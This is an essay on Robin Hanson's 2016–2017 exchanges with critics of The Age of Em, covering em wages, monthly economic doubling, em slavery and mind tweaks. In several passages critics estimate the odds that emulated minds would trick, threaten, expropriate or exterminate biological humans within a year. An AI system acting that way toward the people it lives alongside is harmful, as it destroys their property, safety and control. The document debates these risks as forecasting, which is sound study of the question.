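# Robin Hanson's replies to critics of The Age of Em, 2016–2017

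## The book, its critics and the standard Hanson asked to be judged by

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, published by Oxford University Press on 1 June 2016, forecasts a society in which computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who trained first in physics, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and writes the blog Overcoming Bias. Over the next year or so, economists, futurists, a psychiatrist and a physicist reviewed the book, and Hanson answered many of them on his blog. He replied at greatest length to Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason.

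### The em scenario

"Em" is Hanson's short name for a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Making one would mean scanning the brain in fine detail and then running a model that gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, a technique called whole brain emulation. The em would have the memories and mental habits of the person it came from and could do that person's job, sometimes through a robot body but mostly in virtual reality. Hanson supposes that ems become cheap within perhaps a century, well before anyone writes software of human ability from scratch. He also supposes that nobody will yet understand brains well enough to redesign them, so only small mental tweaks, comparable to the effect of a drug, would be possible.

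Most of the forecast follows from copying. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, retells the scenario at length in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. He imagines Google with a thousand openings for programmers, which it could fill by finding one very good, very hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. Rival ems would undercut one another. Hanson expects almost all wages to have fallen to within a factor of about four of the cost of running an em by the time a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks exist. That is near a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of staying alive. For an em, that cost is mostly hardware, energy and cooling. Economists call an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, when its population grows until wages fall to about subsistence.

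Cheap labour then speeds up growth, because factories could turn out workers as fast as they turn out machines. Hanson's working figure is that the economy would double its output every month; Alexander puts today's doubling time at about fifteen years. The whole era would last only a year or two, but a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so that time would hold a millennium or more of em experience. Hanson says little about what comes after the era.

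Most wages would go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people. All the ems copied from one original human would form a copy clan, which Hanson expects to matter more to its members than families do to us. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but those who owned assets at the start would grow rich and live rather like retirees, away from the em cities.

If an early step in Hanson's argument fails, the later ones fail too. A world that effectively restricted copying would keep wages up, and with labour still scarce, its economy would not double every month. Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming they do. If the analysis were useful only where the assumptions held, these figures would suggest a probability of about one in three that they hold, which is much bolder than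 most of his reviewers were.

### The order of the exchanges

Caplan's posts have dated comments. Hanson's posts are harder to date, so the order here is based mostly on what each one mentions.

- **24 May 2016:** The investor Peter McCluskey posted an early review, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016).
- **28 May:** Alexander's review appeared.
- **1 June:** On release day Caplan posted the favourable half of his review on the economics site Econlib.
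- **Between 1 and 7 June:** Hanson surveyed the first reviews in *Age of Em Criticism*, while still waiting for Caplan's other half.
- **About 7 June:** Caplan published ten criticisms on Econlib (2016).
- **Between 7 and 13 June:** Hanson replied point by point in *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. Caplan condensed his view into a short Econlib assessment about 10 June and answered Hanson's reply in another Econlib post about 13 June.
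- **By 16 June:** Hanson put his questions about accuracy to Caplan, who answered almost at once.
- **Between 16 June and about 3 July:** Caplan tested five random pages of the book in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson disputed the scoring, and Hanson then summarised the research on slavery. The summary was up by 3 July, when an economic historian attacked it in Hansen (2016), *Robin Hanson on Slavery*.
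- **Soon after the slavery summary:** Hanson took stock in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias.
- **17 October:** The two men debated in New York at the Soho Forum (2016), on whether robots will eventually dominate the world and end people's ability to earn wages.
- **2017:** Seth Baum's review appeared in the journal *Futures*. Hanson then replied to a second academic review, by Steve Fuller, some months before its publication in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*.

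### Ten criticisms, six of them "about language"

Hanson began his reply by sorting Caplan's ten criticisms. He wrote that six seemed to be mainly about his language. Two made opposite points about how constant human nature is, and he took the last two, on the treatment of workers and on growth, most seriously.

The label fits several of the six. Caplan objected to calling biological humans "marginalized" in a world where they own most of the wealth, and to using "conservative" for the values of poor farming societies when most readers would take the word politically. Hanson answered that he had borrowed the vocabulary of people who complained at his talks, and that defining every term against the alternatives would have made the book tedious. The dispute over wording continued after the October debate, when Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson had retreated to a sense of "dominate" so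 weak that tractors already dominate agriculture.

But the sixth item on the language list was Caplan's argument that biological humans would probably lose their property, or their lives, within a year or so of the em era's start. Caplan supported this claim about probability with arithmetic. Hanson treated it as a misreading of his tone, saying he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. Caplan replied by asking whether the argument was wrong, and if so why. Hanson later listed three substantive objections from Caplan and did not include this one.

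### The standard in "My Questions For Bryan"

Hanson's general complaint about reviews was reasonable. His book contains hundreds of forecasts, so almost any reader can find some that look mistaken. If readers hear only that a critic has a few disagreements, they learn little about how reliable the critic finds the book as a whole. Hanson therefore proposed a test in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias.

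Hanson wanted critics to judge his forecasts as claims about what would happen if the em scenario came about. He thought the scenario's likelihood and desirability should count for little. He asked critics to judge each forecast by how well it fits what simple, widely accepted academic theory implies once the premises are granted, rather than by whether they believe it, all things considered. He preferred theory on the grounds that nobody has data on the future, which leaves only theory drawn from past data.

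To turn this into a score, Hanson asked critics to imagine a large random sample of tenured social science professors, all assigned to apply standard theory from many fields to the em scenario and make as many forecasts as the theory supports. He then asked where he would fall in the distribution of their results, first for average accuracy and second for the number of forecasts.

Caplan answered on Econlib with the 20th percentile for accuracy and the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for number. He also objected to the test itself, arguing that everything depends on which people get emulated and that no simple standard theory covers that. If owners copied the most "robot-like" people and kept them as slaves, he argued, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong.

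Caplan's placement of Hanson at the 20th percentile is hard to make sense of. Hanson had asked to be compared with other professors, and if theory can't predict who gets emulated, they would face the same gap. Four in five of them would still have to do better than Hanson, and Caplan did not explain how. His objection is much better than his number, because *The Age of Em* does need a view about who gets copied. Hanson supplies one, that competition will select the most productive people. Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, an account of the October debate, reports that the two men still disagreed about this, with Hanson expecting scans of the best workers and Caplan expecting scans of the most docile.

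On 16 June Hanson added a reply to his post, arguing that most of the book hardly depends on em personality. He listed forecasts that would still hold: fast population growth that pushes wages down, traffic congestion that limits the size of cities, delays in virtual reality that depend on how fast a mind runs, training a few copies and using many, and heavy use of "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. The list is good, but it comes entirely from the book's economics and engineering, not from the chapters on love, religion, swearing or friendship, where personality would presumably matter a great deal. Caplan tested five random pages, drawn from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and changed his estimate only from 90% wrong to 80%.

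A forecast can meet Hanson's standard by following accepted theory and still be false, if the theory stops working in an em world. Caplan made this objection about growth in his 13 June post, accusing Hanson of mechanically applying a standard model to a situation it was never built for. There is also some doubt about how much of the book is consensus. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who admired the book, warned that much of what it presents as uncontroversial would prove highly controversial.

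### Can anyone forecast this far ahead?

Hanson had anticipated the doubt, and he answers it in the book with examples of successful forecasting. He cites a collection of about a thousand technology forecasts that beat chance even 10 to 25 years ahead, and a 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, whose forecasts were 80% correct on computing and communications and 50% correct on other technology. He also says that the engineer John Watkins, in a 1900 article, did a good job of foreseeing many basic features of society a century ahead.

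Alexander counted 28 predictions by Watkins and judged only eight even somewhat correct. He was generous in including the prediction that Americans would grow two inches taller, since Watkins predicted a life expectancy of fifty in the same sentence. The failed predictions include strawberries as large as apples, the extermination of all insects, and an English alphabet without C, X and Q. When Watkins was right, he had usually predicted that people would get a technology slightly beyond what already existed. The other cases in Hanson's list looked only a few decades ahead and mostly concerned single numbers, so Watkins is the only precedent comparable in scope to *The Age of Em*.

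Eight in 28 is 29%, close to Hanson's own floor of 30%, although the two figures measure different things. Alexander granted that Hanson was not explicitly overconfident. He was bothered by the detail, including two pages on how people of the far future might swear, and by the assumption that stronger competition would push future societies towards efficient institutions. Watkins had used the same reasoning to predict that three letters would disappear from the alphabet. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson noted Alexander's view that he had overstated the record of past forecasters, but did not answer it there.

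He did answer the physicist Richard Jones, the harshest of the early reviewers. Jones thought emulation was a distant prospect, and he also doubted that knowledge of human nature and societies is robust enough to predict the character of "post-human" ones. He found Hanson's frequent refusal to make a firm prediction commendable, but awkward for a book whose thesis is that prediction is possible. He also asked how anyone knows what foragers valued, since few forager societies survived into historical times and what we know of them comes through the biases of the people who recorded them. This doubt bears on Hanson's prediction that ems, being poor, will move back towards the values of farmers and away from those of foragers.

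Hanson replied that he would rather rely on the experts in each field than on a physicist's general scepticism. He pointed out that economists apply economics to past and distant societies with different technology, and that anthropologists think they can understand the cultures they visit. This is a fair defence of applying social science to the societies humans have had, but it gives less support for extending it to ems, which is what Jones doubted. The reply also does not address Jones's point that only a few forager societies lasted long enough for anyone to visit.

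In "Social Science Critics", an undated post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that many critics of the book are really critics of social science, happy to use physics or computer science to guess at the future but not economics or psychology. Commenters objected that he had skipped two well-known problems. One was the replication crisis: many published findings, especially in psychology, do not hold up when other researchers repeat the study. The other was that psychologists draw most of their subjects from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Someone who speaks of the book as their own, presumably Hanson, replied that how well a topic generalises is a separate matter from how sloppy its researchers are, and that he had tried to stick to the less sloppy work and to flag weak guesses.

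Another commenter predicted that virtually every em would run on the equivalent of some super drug, and noted that even fairly mild drugs can change how people socialise. One reply was that much of economics is robust enough to describe people on amphetamines. The next response accepted this for economics but not for psychology or sociology. It argued that economics might describe even extraterrestrials, but that there is no reason to expect them to pair off or socialise as humans do, and that drug-like changes to em brains could upset the balances on which such habits depend.

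### Baum's review

Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, was friendlier to the method than Jones had been. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, welcomed a book about uploading that drew on social science, since most writers on the subject come from physical science, computing or philosophy. He criticised the book's execution. For instance, to support the claim that ems would gain by crowding into cities, Hanson cites a press article on the size of Amazon's data centres. Em cities might be large for similar reasons, but the size of data centres does not show that they would be. Hanson had given Caplan a better argument a year earlier in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, where he said that fast ems would notice signal delays even across a single city. Baum also thought that the pages on prediction markets, a longstanding interest of Hanson's,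 contained little about ems and mainly promoted using such markets today.

Baum's most serious objection falls outside the standard Hanson had proposed. The book favours the em transition and suggests subsidies to bring it about sooner. Baum found the case for this unpersuasive and possibly dangerous, because he expected ems to trick or threaten biological humans out of their wealth. Hanson had asked critics to mostly set aside whether the scenario was good. That is reasonable for a forecast, but much less so for a proposal to spend money making it come true. Hanson mentioned Baum's review in the opening lines of his reply to Fuller's, but did not answer it there.

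## Economic theory and history: wages, growth and the fate of biological humans

### Why copying would push wages down

Hanson had worked out the wage argument more than twenty years before the book, in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994). He imagines a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his earlier word for an em, and who doesn't much mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which it would if a lawyer's pay covered some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no starting money, since a lender could buy its hardware and be repaid from its wages. Unless someone forcibly stops her, she keeps agreeing until pay falls to the lowest income she would accept.

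Suppose, purely for illustration, that running an em lawyer costs $10 a year and that a year's training costs $1,000, shared among a thousand copies. Each copy then costs $11 a year. If lawyers earn $100 a year, each new copy makes an $89 profit. As copies multiply, they compete for less valuable work and pay falls, but even at $50 a new copy makes $39. Copying remains profitable until wages fall close to $11. Even if most em lawyers refuse to work for less than $50, wages will still fall well below that if one good lawyer is willing to copy herself for $12, because her copies will take the jobs.

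In an interview before publication, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson added that the wage must also include whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job, because a single clan with no rival could hold out for more. The book assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. Caplan mostly agrees with Hanson about wages, and quoted that passage with approval in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He thinks the Malthusian model has failed for biological humans for centuries but will hold once minds can be copied like software.

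Peter St Onge, another economist, put em wages at ten billion times subsistence, because building and maintaining the ems' world would cost so little per life. Hanson replied in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews* on Overcoming Bias that St Onge apparently couldn't imagine very low marginal productivity, meaning the output that one extra worker adds. This is more a remark about St Onge than an argument, but the argument is easy to supply. Low running costs are a reason to make more copies. An em who earned ten billion times her costs could pay for ten billion more of herself. St Onge would have to show that there was equally valuable work for all of them, because otherwise the gap between wages and costs wouldn't last.

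In his review on Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey asked for a more precise figure, since wages "somewhat close" to subsistence could be 50% above it or 1% above it. Hanson admitted that he had left the number out because he had no strong basis for one. He guessed that the productivity gap between workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles would shrink to a factor of 1.1 or 1.2, from two in the United States today and five in the developing world. That might give a typical em two spare hours a day, which he expected most ems to spend competing for status, perhaps at work. An unsigned comment under McCluskey's review, evidently Hanson's, puts typical pay at 10% above subsistence. McCluskey also doubted that "poor" was the right word. He found it at least as plausible to describe ems as richer than people today, with high living expenses.

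Hanson tells readers who find such wages scary that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived on the equivalent. Caplan objected on Econlib that a middle-class American whose child was destined for a subsistence wage would feel worse on hearing that nearly every animal had shared that fate. Hanson answered that calling something "worth remembering" isn't the same as telling people not to worry, and that he has no duty to make readers like the age of em. Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Caplan has a point, because Hanson concludes in his own summary of the book that the em world does well by utilitarian criteria, since so many creatures would find their lives worth living. That is a much stronger claim than saying that past poverty is worth remembering.

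### Could a taboo or a law keep wages up?

Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying yourself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson first answered that wages would still have to fall if ems copied themselves at anything like the rate of teenage pregnancy. This is convincing because a few people who ignore the taboo can fill every job with their copies, as in the contract lawyer example.

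His second answer, in *Age of Em Criticism*, was that through most of history before industry, taboos against having children didn't prevent marginal productivity from typically being very low. But people who lived under those taboos wanted sex whether or not they wanted children, and ems can have sex without making copies. Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Econlib, noted that the Malthusian model depends on the biological drive to reproduce, and asked why ems would want as many ems as possible. Hanson's theory can answer him, because wages and loans supply the motive, though farmers and ems then have low wages for different reasons. The failure of taboos among farmers is therefore only weak evidence about ems.

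It is even less informative about a law enforced with inspectors and penalties. On laws, Hanson relies on other arguments. He accepts in the book that strong global coordination could limit copying, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that an em costs $10 a year to create while the market wage is $100. Many people would be tempted to keep hidden em slaves, and catching them might require continually inspecting every object that could house a computer.

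This is a good reason to expect cheating but a weaker reason to expect wages to collapse. A few thousand hidden copies wouldn't set the wage in an economy of billions, and enough copies to set it would be hard to hide because they would need a great deal of hardware, power and cooling. Hanson's better argument is about competition between places. He told io9 that if most governments were slow and cautious about the first ems, the em economy would blossom in the few places that allowed quick adoption, and those places would soon dominate the world. How soon depends on how much faster they would grow, so Hanson's case against a legal limit rests partly on his growth forecast, which is the most disputed of his forecasts.

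### Doubling every month

Once factories can make workers as well as machines, the time they take to reproduce their own machinery roughly indicates how fast the whole economy can grow. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories now take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to those they contain. He also cites 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. Such a printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long.

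Hanson's other estimate comes from history. He assumes that the next era will outpace industry by about the same factor as industry outpaced farming, or farming outpaced foraging, which gives a doubling time of between a week and a month. He calls this a weak clue, though one of the few available, and uses a month, the slow end of the range, as his working figure.

If output doubled every month, it would reach 4,096 times its starting level after one year and nearly 17 million times after two. The two-year figure falls within the range of thousands to perhaps billions that Ronald Bailey gave in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Today's economy doubles every 15 years, which means it grows a little under 5% a year. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled that rate. In his short Econlib assessment, he added that the world economy will never double in a single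 year, whatever happens with AI.

Caplan argued that bottlenecks, even zoning, could slow everything down. Even the friendliest governments have plenty of regulatory hurdles, he said, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. Natural resources and good locations would run short, and if ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Hanson replied that the same reasoning could have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Growth rates rose more than fiftyfold each time, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status*, and each jump took less than one doubling time of the older economy. Obstacles probably delayed both transitions, but people overcame them. He asked whether Caplan really believed that nobody would ever overcome the obstacles to an em economy, even when doing so might let one city or nation dominate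 the world.

Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century. But if ems did arrive, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree.

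Neither man proved his case. Hanson's factory figure shows how quickly machinery can reproduce when its suppliers deliver on time, but not whether mines, power stations and construction sites could keep up through twelve doublings in a row. Two past jumps in growth are also a very small sample, and they don't quite support his forecast of a one-month doubling time. A fiftyfold increase in today's growth rate would make the economy double every three to four months, and doubling every month would require an increase of about 180 times. The reward for removing obstacles gives people a reason to try, but this helps much more with zoning rules than with a limited supply of copper.

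Caplan's position has the larger gap, though. He never derived the one-in-a-million figure, and nobody polled the growth economists. A list of things that might slow an economy can't justify that much confidence, particularly when the argument assumes that labour, the main input, is no longer scarce. Because he doubted that growth would even double, he also needed to show that the bottlenecks would limit it almost immediately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, asked him in the Econlib comments which piece of infrastructure could not double in a year under any amount of technological progress, and Caplan's post doesn't name one.

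In his review, the sociologist Steve Fuller wrote that the energy needed for computers to do the work of human brains remained prohibitive in practice, and that an em civilisation might consume more of the Earth's energy than ours does. Hanson replied that he had estimated that ems would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed. He wrote that energy might eventually limit an em economy, but he doubted that this would happen within the one or two years he expected it to last.

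The first half of that reply deals with the cost of one em, but growth depends on the total for all ems. People now use nearly 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would exceed that sunlight in a little over 13 months. Hanson could answer that em output would need far less energy per dollar, or that the em economy would start small. Either would delay the limit, but a forecast of monthly doubling for two years needs some such answer. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a later Cold Takes essay that reaches a similar forecast by similar reasoning, includes the qualification that an economy that could copy people might double every year or month "on its way to hitting the limits".

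### Rich, idle and "marginalized"

Caplan objected strongly to the word "marginalized" because a $100 stake that kept pace with an economy that doubled every month would be worth about $410,000 after a year. He wrote that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginal just because they never ran a company, just as nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling the cars themselves.

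Hanson's best answer to the shareholder comparison is a comment on Econlib, where he asked another reader to consider how much "control" stockholders have over public firms. The human share of wealth would also shrink during the era, even as the total grew, so an initial majority stake need not last. Caplan's description also fits the average human better than it fits everyone, since a person who begins with nothing would still have nothing after twelve doublings. Hanson told Fuller that he expects high inequality in capital ownership to continue, and he had told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity".

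Caplan also complained about how little space the book gives to biological humans. Hanson had defended this by saying that very little happens to them during the em era. Caplan found this defense bizarre, since by Hanson's own account they become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their religion and party politics. These are reasonable questions, even about so short an era.

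### Would they survive the year?

Hanson hopes that biological humans will be treated like retirees. We don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and partly because we have social ties to them. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a year is around 40%.

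If humans face the same independent 0.5% risk of losing their property in each em generation, their chance of keeping it through *n* generations is 0.995 to the power *n*. The cumulative risk reaches 40% only after about 102 generations, or some 2,550 years of em experience at 25 years per generation. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so it experiences only a thousand years in a calendar year. That is 40 generations, which gives a cumulative risk of about 18%. Reaching Caplan's figure would therefore require faster ems, shorter generations or more than one calendar year.

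It is also unclear what would count as a generation. Ems don't age as we do, and Hanson expects them to stay competitive for up to a few centuries. If a new generation took over every subjective century, a year would contain ten generations and the risk would be about 5%. Caplan's assumption of independence matters less. If em institutions were equally likely to be perfectly safe for humans or to carry a 1% risk per generation, the average would still be 0.5%, but the risk over 102 generations would fall from 40% to 32%. Caplan thought the true figure was higher, because the risk would rise as ems developed a separate identity and lost their ties to humans who contributed no work.

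So the 40% is shaky, but Caplan is right that a risk that looks negligible per generation can become serious within a year. In his written reply, Hanson said he had offered only a hope, and he didn't dispute any step of the argument. He came closer to an answer at the Soho Forum in October 2016. By Caplan's account on Econlib, Hanson eventually put the chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30% and wasn't sure what he had actually said. Even with 30% as a ceiling, he concedes a great deal, because extermination is worse than the expropriation Caplan had calculated, and the 18% that Caplan's assumptions give with 25-year generations is below that ceiling.

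Caplan did not expect a massacre. He told the Soho Forum that people bred lovable dogs from fierce wolves and would be just as choosy about whom to emulate, so the danger existed only if Hanson was right about who gets copied. Creators reports that as many audience members switched from yes to no as from no to yes.

Fuller raised a similar worry, based on how humanity has treated animals, including its nearest primate relatives. He suggested that ems who had changed enough might find human needs hard to relate to and neglect them. Hanson thought people identify more readily with their ancestors than with their descendants. He noted that most people who imagine stepping out of a *Star Trek* transporter regard the person who stepped in as themselves, but only half of those who imagine stepping in feel the same about the person who comes out. He therefore thought humans were more likely to reject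 ems than ems were to reject humans, which would matter most early on, while human opinions still counted. But he granted that with enough change ems could eventually see humans more as we see animals, and he said humans should worry most about whatever even faster-changing regime comes after the em era.

The two economists also disagreed about how bad human extinction would be. In June 2016 Caplan asked Hanson, on Econlib, to rate some futures from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they died out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the em stage. If biological humans went extinct a year after that stage was reached, he would lower the 5 to 4.9. That drop is a thirtieth of the 3 points gained by reaching the em stage. Caplan replied there that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, however many ems there were, and that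 the ratings explained Hanson's lack of interest in mankind in the book. Hanson protested in the comments that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is.

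## Research on work and slavery: what em minds would be like

The wage forecast depends only on copying being cheap. The chapters on em friendship, identity and daily life also depend on ems staying recognisably human, because Hanson bases them mostly on research into how people behave today. Alexander and Caplan both doubted that competition would leave ems human enough for this to work. Alexander thought employers would alter em minds, while Caplan thought they would choose obedient ones from the start.

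### Drugs without side effects

Hanson suggests in the book that ems might use mind tweaks to suppress sexuality, since sex takes time and ems don't need it to reproduce. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, expected this to happen almost as soon as the em era began, because a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does it. He also considered stimulants such as Adderall, whose main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, and its employer can reload it from a backup if the drug ruins its mind. A tweak could also act on only one region of the brain. Employers would therefore have no reason not to keep every worker on a permanent simulated stimulant, and a worker whose mind drifted would get a higher dose.

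Alexander also raised "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which takes surgery today but would take only a line of code for an em. An em who controlled her own stimulation would have no use for leisure. If her boss controlled it, he thought, her position would be far more abject than slavery. He expected researchers to find such tweaks quickly, since they could run randomised trials on thousands of identical copies and restore any that died.

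Alexander feared that this would lead to something like the "Ascended Economy", his name for a future he attributed to the philosopher Nick Land. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines and algorithms. Algorithm-run banks then replace the shareholders, and the only customers left are trucks that carry raw materials to other such companies. Output keeps growing, but nobody benefits. He saw almost no interesting difference between this and a world of fully tweaked ems, who would never have a thought beyond the task in front of them.

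In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks produce more, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help with that. These habits all arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expected ems to keep and repurpose most of them.

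Research does show that breaks help, but it studied unmodified brains. *The Age of Em* cites findings that mental fatigue lowers performance by 0.1% a minute and rest restores 1% a minute, so an hour's work lowers performance by 6% and six minutes' rest restores it. Alexander claims that someone will find a way to change those numbers. Even without such a change, employers could avoid breaks by saving a rested em, running a copy until it tires, then deleting that copy and starting another. Hanson expects many spurs to last only about an hour, so even if breaks are as valuable as he says, a great many ems would never take one.

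His evolutionary argument has a similar weakness, because a habit that helped foragers compete would not necessarily help an em write software. Hanson makes much the same point about pain in *The Future of Slavery*, a review of research that he posted about a month later. He thinks pain may be maladaptive now because the modern world differs so much from the one in which it evolved.

Hanson limited his claim to the early em era and offered no long-term assurances. This makes the claim easier to defend, because crude tweaks might well do more harm than good at first. But the early era may be short, since em researchers would live through a thousand years in one calendar year and have strong reasons to hurry. A commenter under Hanson's reply pointed out that if a tweak let an em do the same work with 10% less computing power, copies of that em could fill a whole industry. If the tweak's inventors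 charged those copies 5% of their wages, they would collect 5% of the industry's pay until someone did better.

Hanson and Alexander also disagreed about whether ems' work-focused lives would be worth much. Hanson thought Alexander overvalued leisure, and noted that Alexander himself works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays. He said that most of the people we celebrate are workaholics, so we should be able to find value in work-focused ems. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a life of work is worthless, but a poor one to the fear that an employer will decide what a worker enjoys. When Hanson quotes the review, he omits the passage on reward centres, and his reply doesn't address it.

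### The most "robot-like" people

Caplan asked on Econlib why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of humble workaholics with little personal life, content to serve their employers, which would make most of the book's detail wrong. His argument doesn't depend on tweaking em minds, because if a thousand or so people supply most of the world's workers, whoever chooses them can be extremely picky.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that people have already varied widely in how much they work and obey. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and employees in rich countries now accept more open ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand them all by analogy with ourselves. But these examples are averages for whole populations, and Caplan was talking about a few people from the far end of the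 range.

Hanson had a better reply, asking which end of the human range ems would come from. He thought the best analogy for ems was the few hundred most productive people in the world today. In his response to Caplan's audit, also on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the most productive people he knew weren't remotely robot-like, and asked Caplan to name any workers who were. Caplan named none in his two posts on em slavery in July 2016. Still, today's most productive people rose in a market that also rewards bargaining, self-promotion and changing jobs, so an owner who had no use for those traits would not necessarily pick the same people.

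### Would terror work?

The Age of Em argues that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan objected that free workers would quit. This is a good objection, because a method that drives staff away will be rare in a free labour market even if it would work on people who can't leave. Caplan's example of such people was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed.

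Hanson replied that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical work, and that Soviet and Nazi slaves weren't known for their productivity. Caplan answered on Econlib that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that the Soviet and Nazi camps existed mainly to crush enemies. He also explained that slave owners in the past often added rewards to punishments because they didn't know what each slave could do, and would have punished many who were already doing their best. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of his slaves. Because most ems would be copies of a few people, their owners would know far more about what each worker could do and could rely more heavily on threats.

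The Soviet nuclear scientists are weak evidence for this. American scientists, who could resign, had already built a bomb in about three years. The Soviet programme took about four, with the help of stolen American designs. The United States had far more money, so the comparison doesn't prove that terror slowed the Soviet scientists. But Caplan gave no reason to think they would have done worse without terror.

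### What Hanson found in the slavery literature

Caplan told Hanson to read the research on slavery. Hanson's summary of it treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which people have divided in four main ways. Under "full control", the owner holds all these rights and uses pain to force the person to do specific, disliked work, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Under "mixed control", the worker decides many details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status. Under "debt", people are mostly free to choose their job and home while they pay off a loan or hand over a share of their income. Under "ransom", the owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates, often on credit.

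Mixed control was more common for domestic slaves, slaves who had good opportunities to escape or sabotage the work, and complex jobs that needed discretion, attentiveness or creativity. Checking whether a rower is rowing is much easier than checking whether someone whose job is to notice problems has noticed one and kept quiet. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would be efficient only in some corners of the em economy, and that elsewhere debt would work just as well because slavery hurts motivation.

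He also argued from how the first ems would be made. Early scans would destroy the brain, and he expects the people scanned to be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. On Overcoming Bias he wrote that either the first people scanned see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or someone kills them against their will. Caplan doesn't answer this in his July posts. But Hanson expects scans of the most promising young children to follow soon after, and a young child isn't a volunteer in the same sense. He also grants that attitudes might change, and that if slavery became legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. His case would then depend on slavery being inefficient.

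Hanson lists several trends that work against slavery today, including stronger states, fewer wars, better credit markets and more complex jobs. The only opposing trends he could think of were that monitoring is getting easier and escape harder. He expects slavery to keep declining if all these trends continue in the same proportions. For ems they probably wouldn't, because an owner could pause an em or restore it from a backup, and an em could escape only to another computer where someone was willing to run it.

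Hanson found no data on docility, meaning readiness to obey without resistance, among slaves. Personality researchers group docility under passivity, which is most strongly correlated with neuroticism, and he took this as a sign against docility because neurotic people are less productive. That inference is shaky. *Personality influences individual productivity and wages*, an article on a London School of Economics blog, notes that emotionally stable workers earn more, but perhaps only because they negotiate better or their managers like them more. A more direct clue in Hanson's own summary is that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves whom the seller guaranteed not to run away, which suggests that they valued obedience. They also paid more for artisan skills.

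Bradley Hansen, an economic historian, had no idea what an em was and commented only on the history. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South. Hansen replied that the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had said that the role of sex was overrated because white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Hansen said that nobody knows the true figure, and that in some interviews as many as 10% of former slaves reported a white father. He knew of no historian who equates indentured servitude with slavery. He also questioned Hanson's suggestion that credit market failures might explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors, since the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves.

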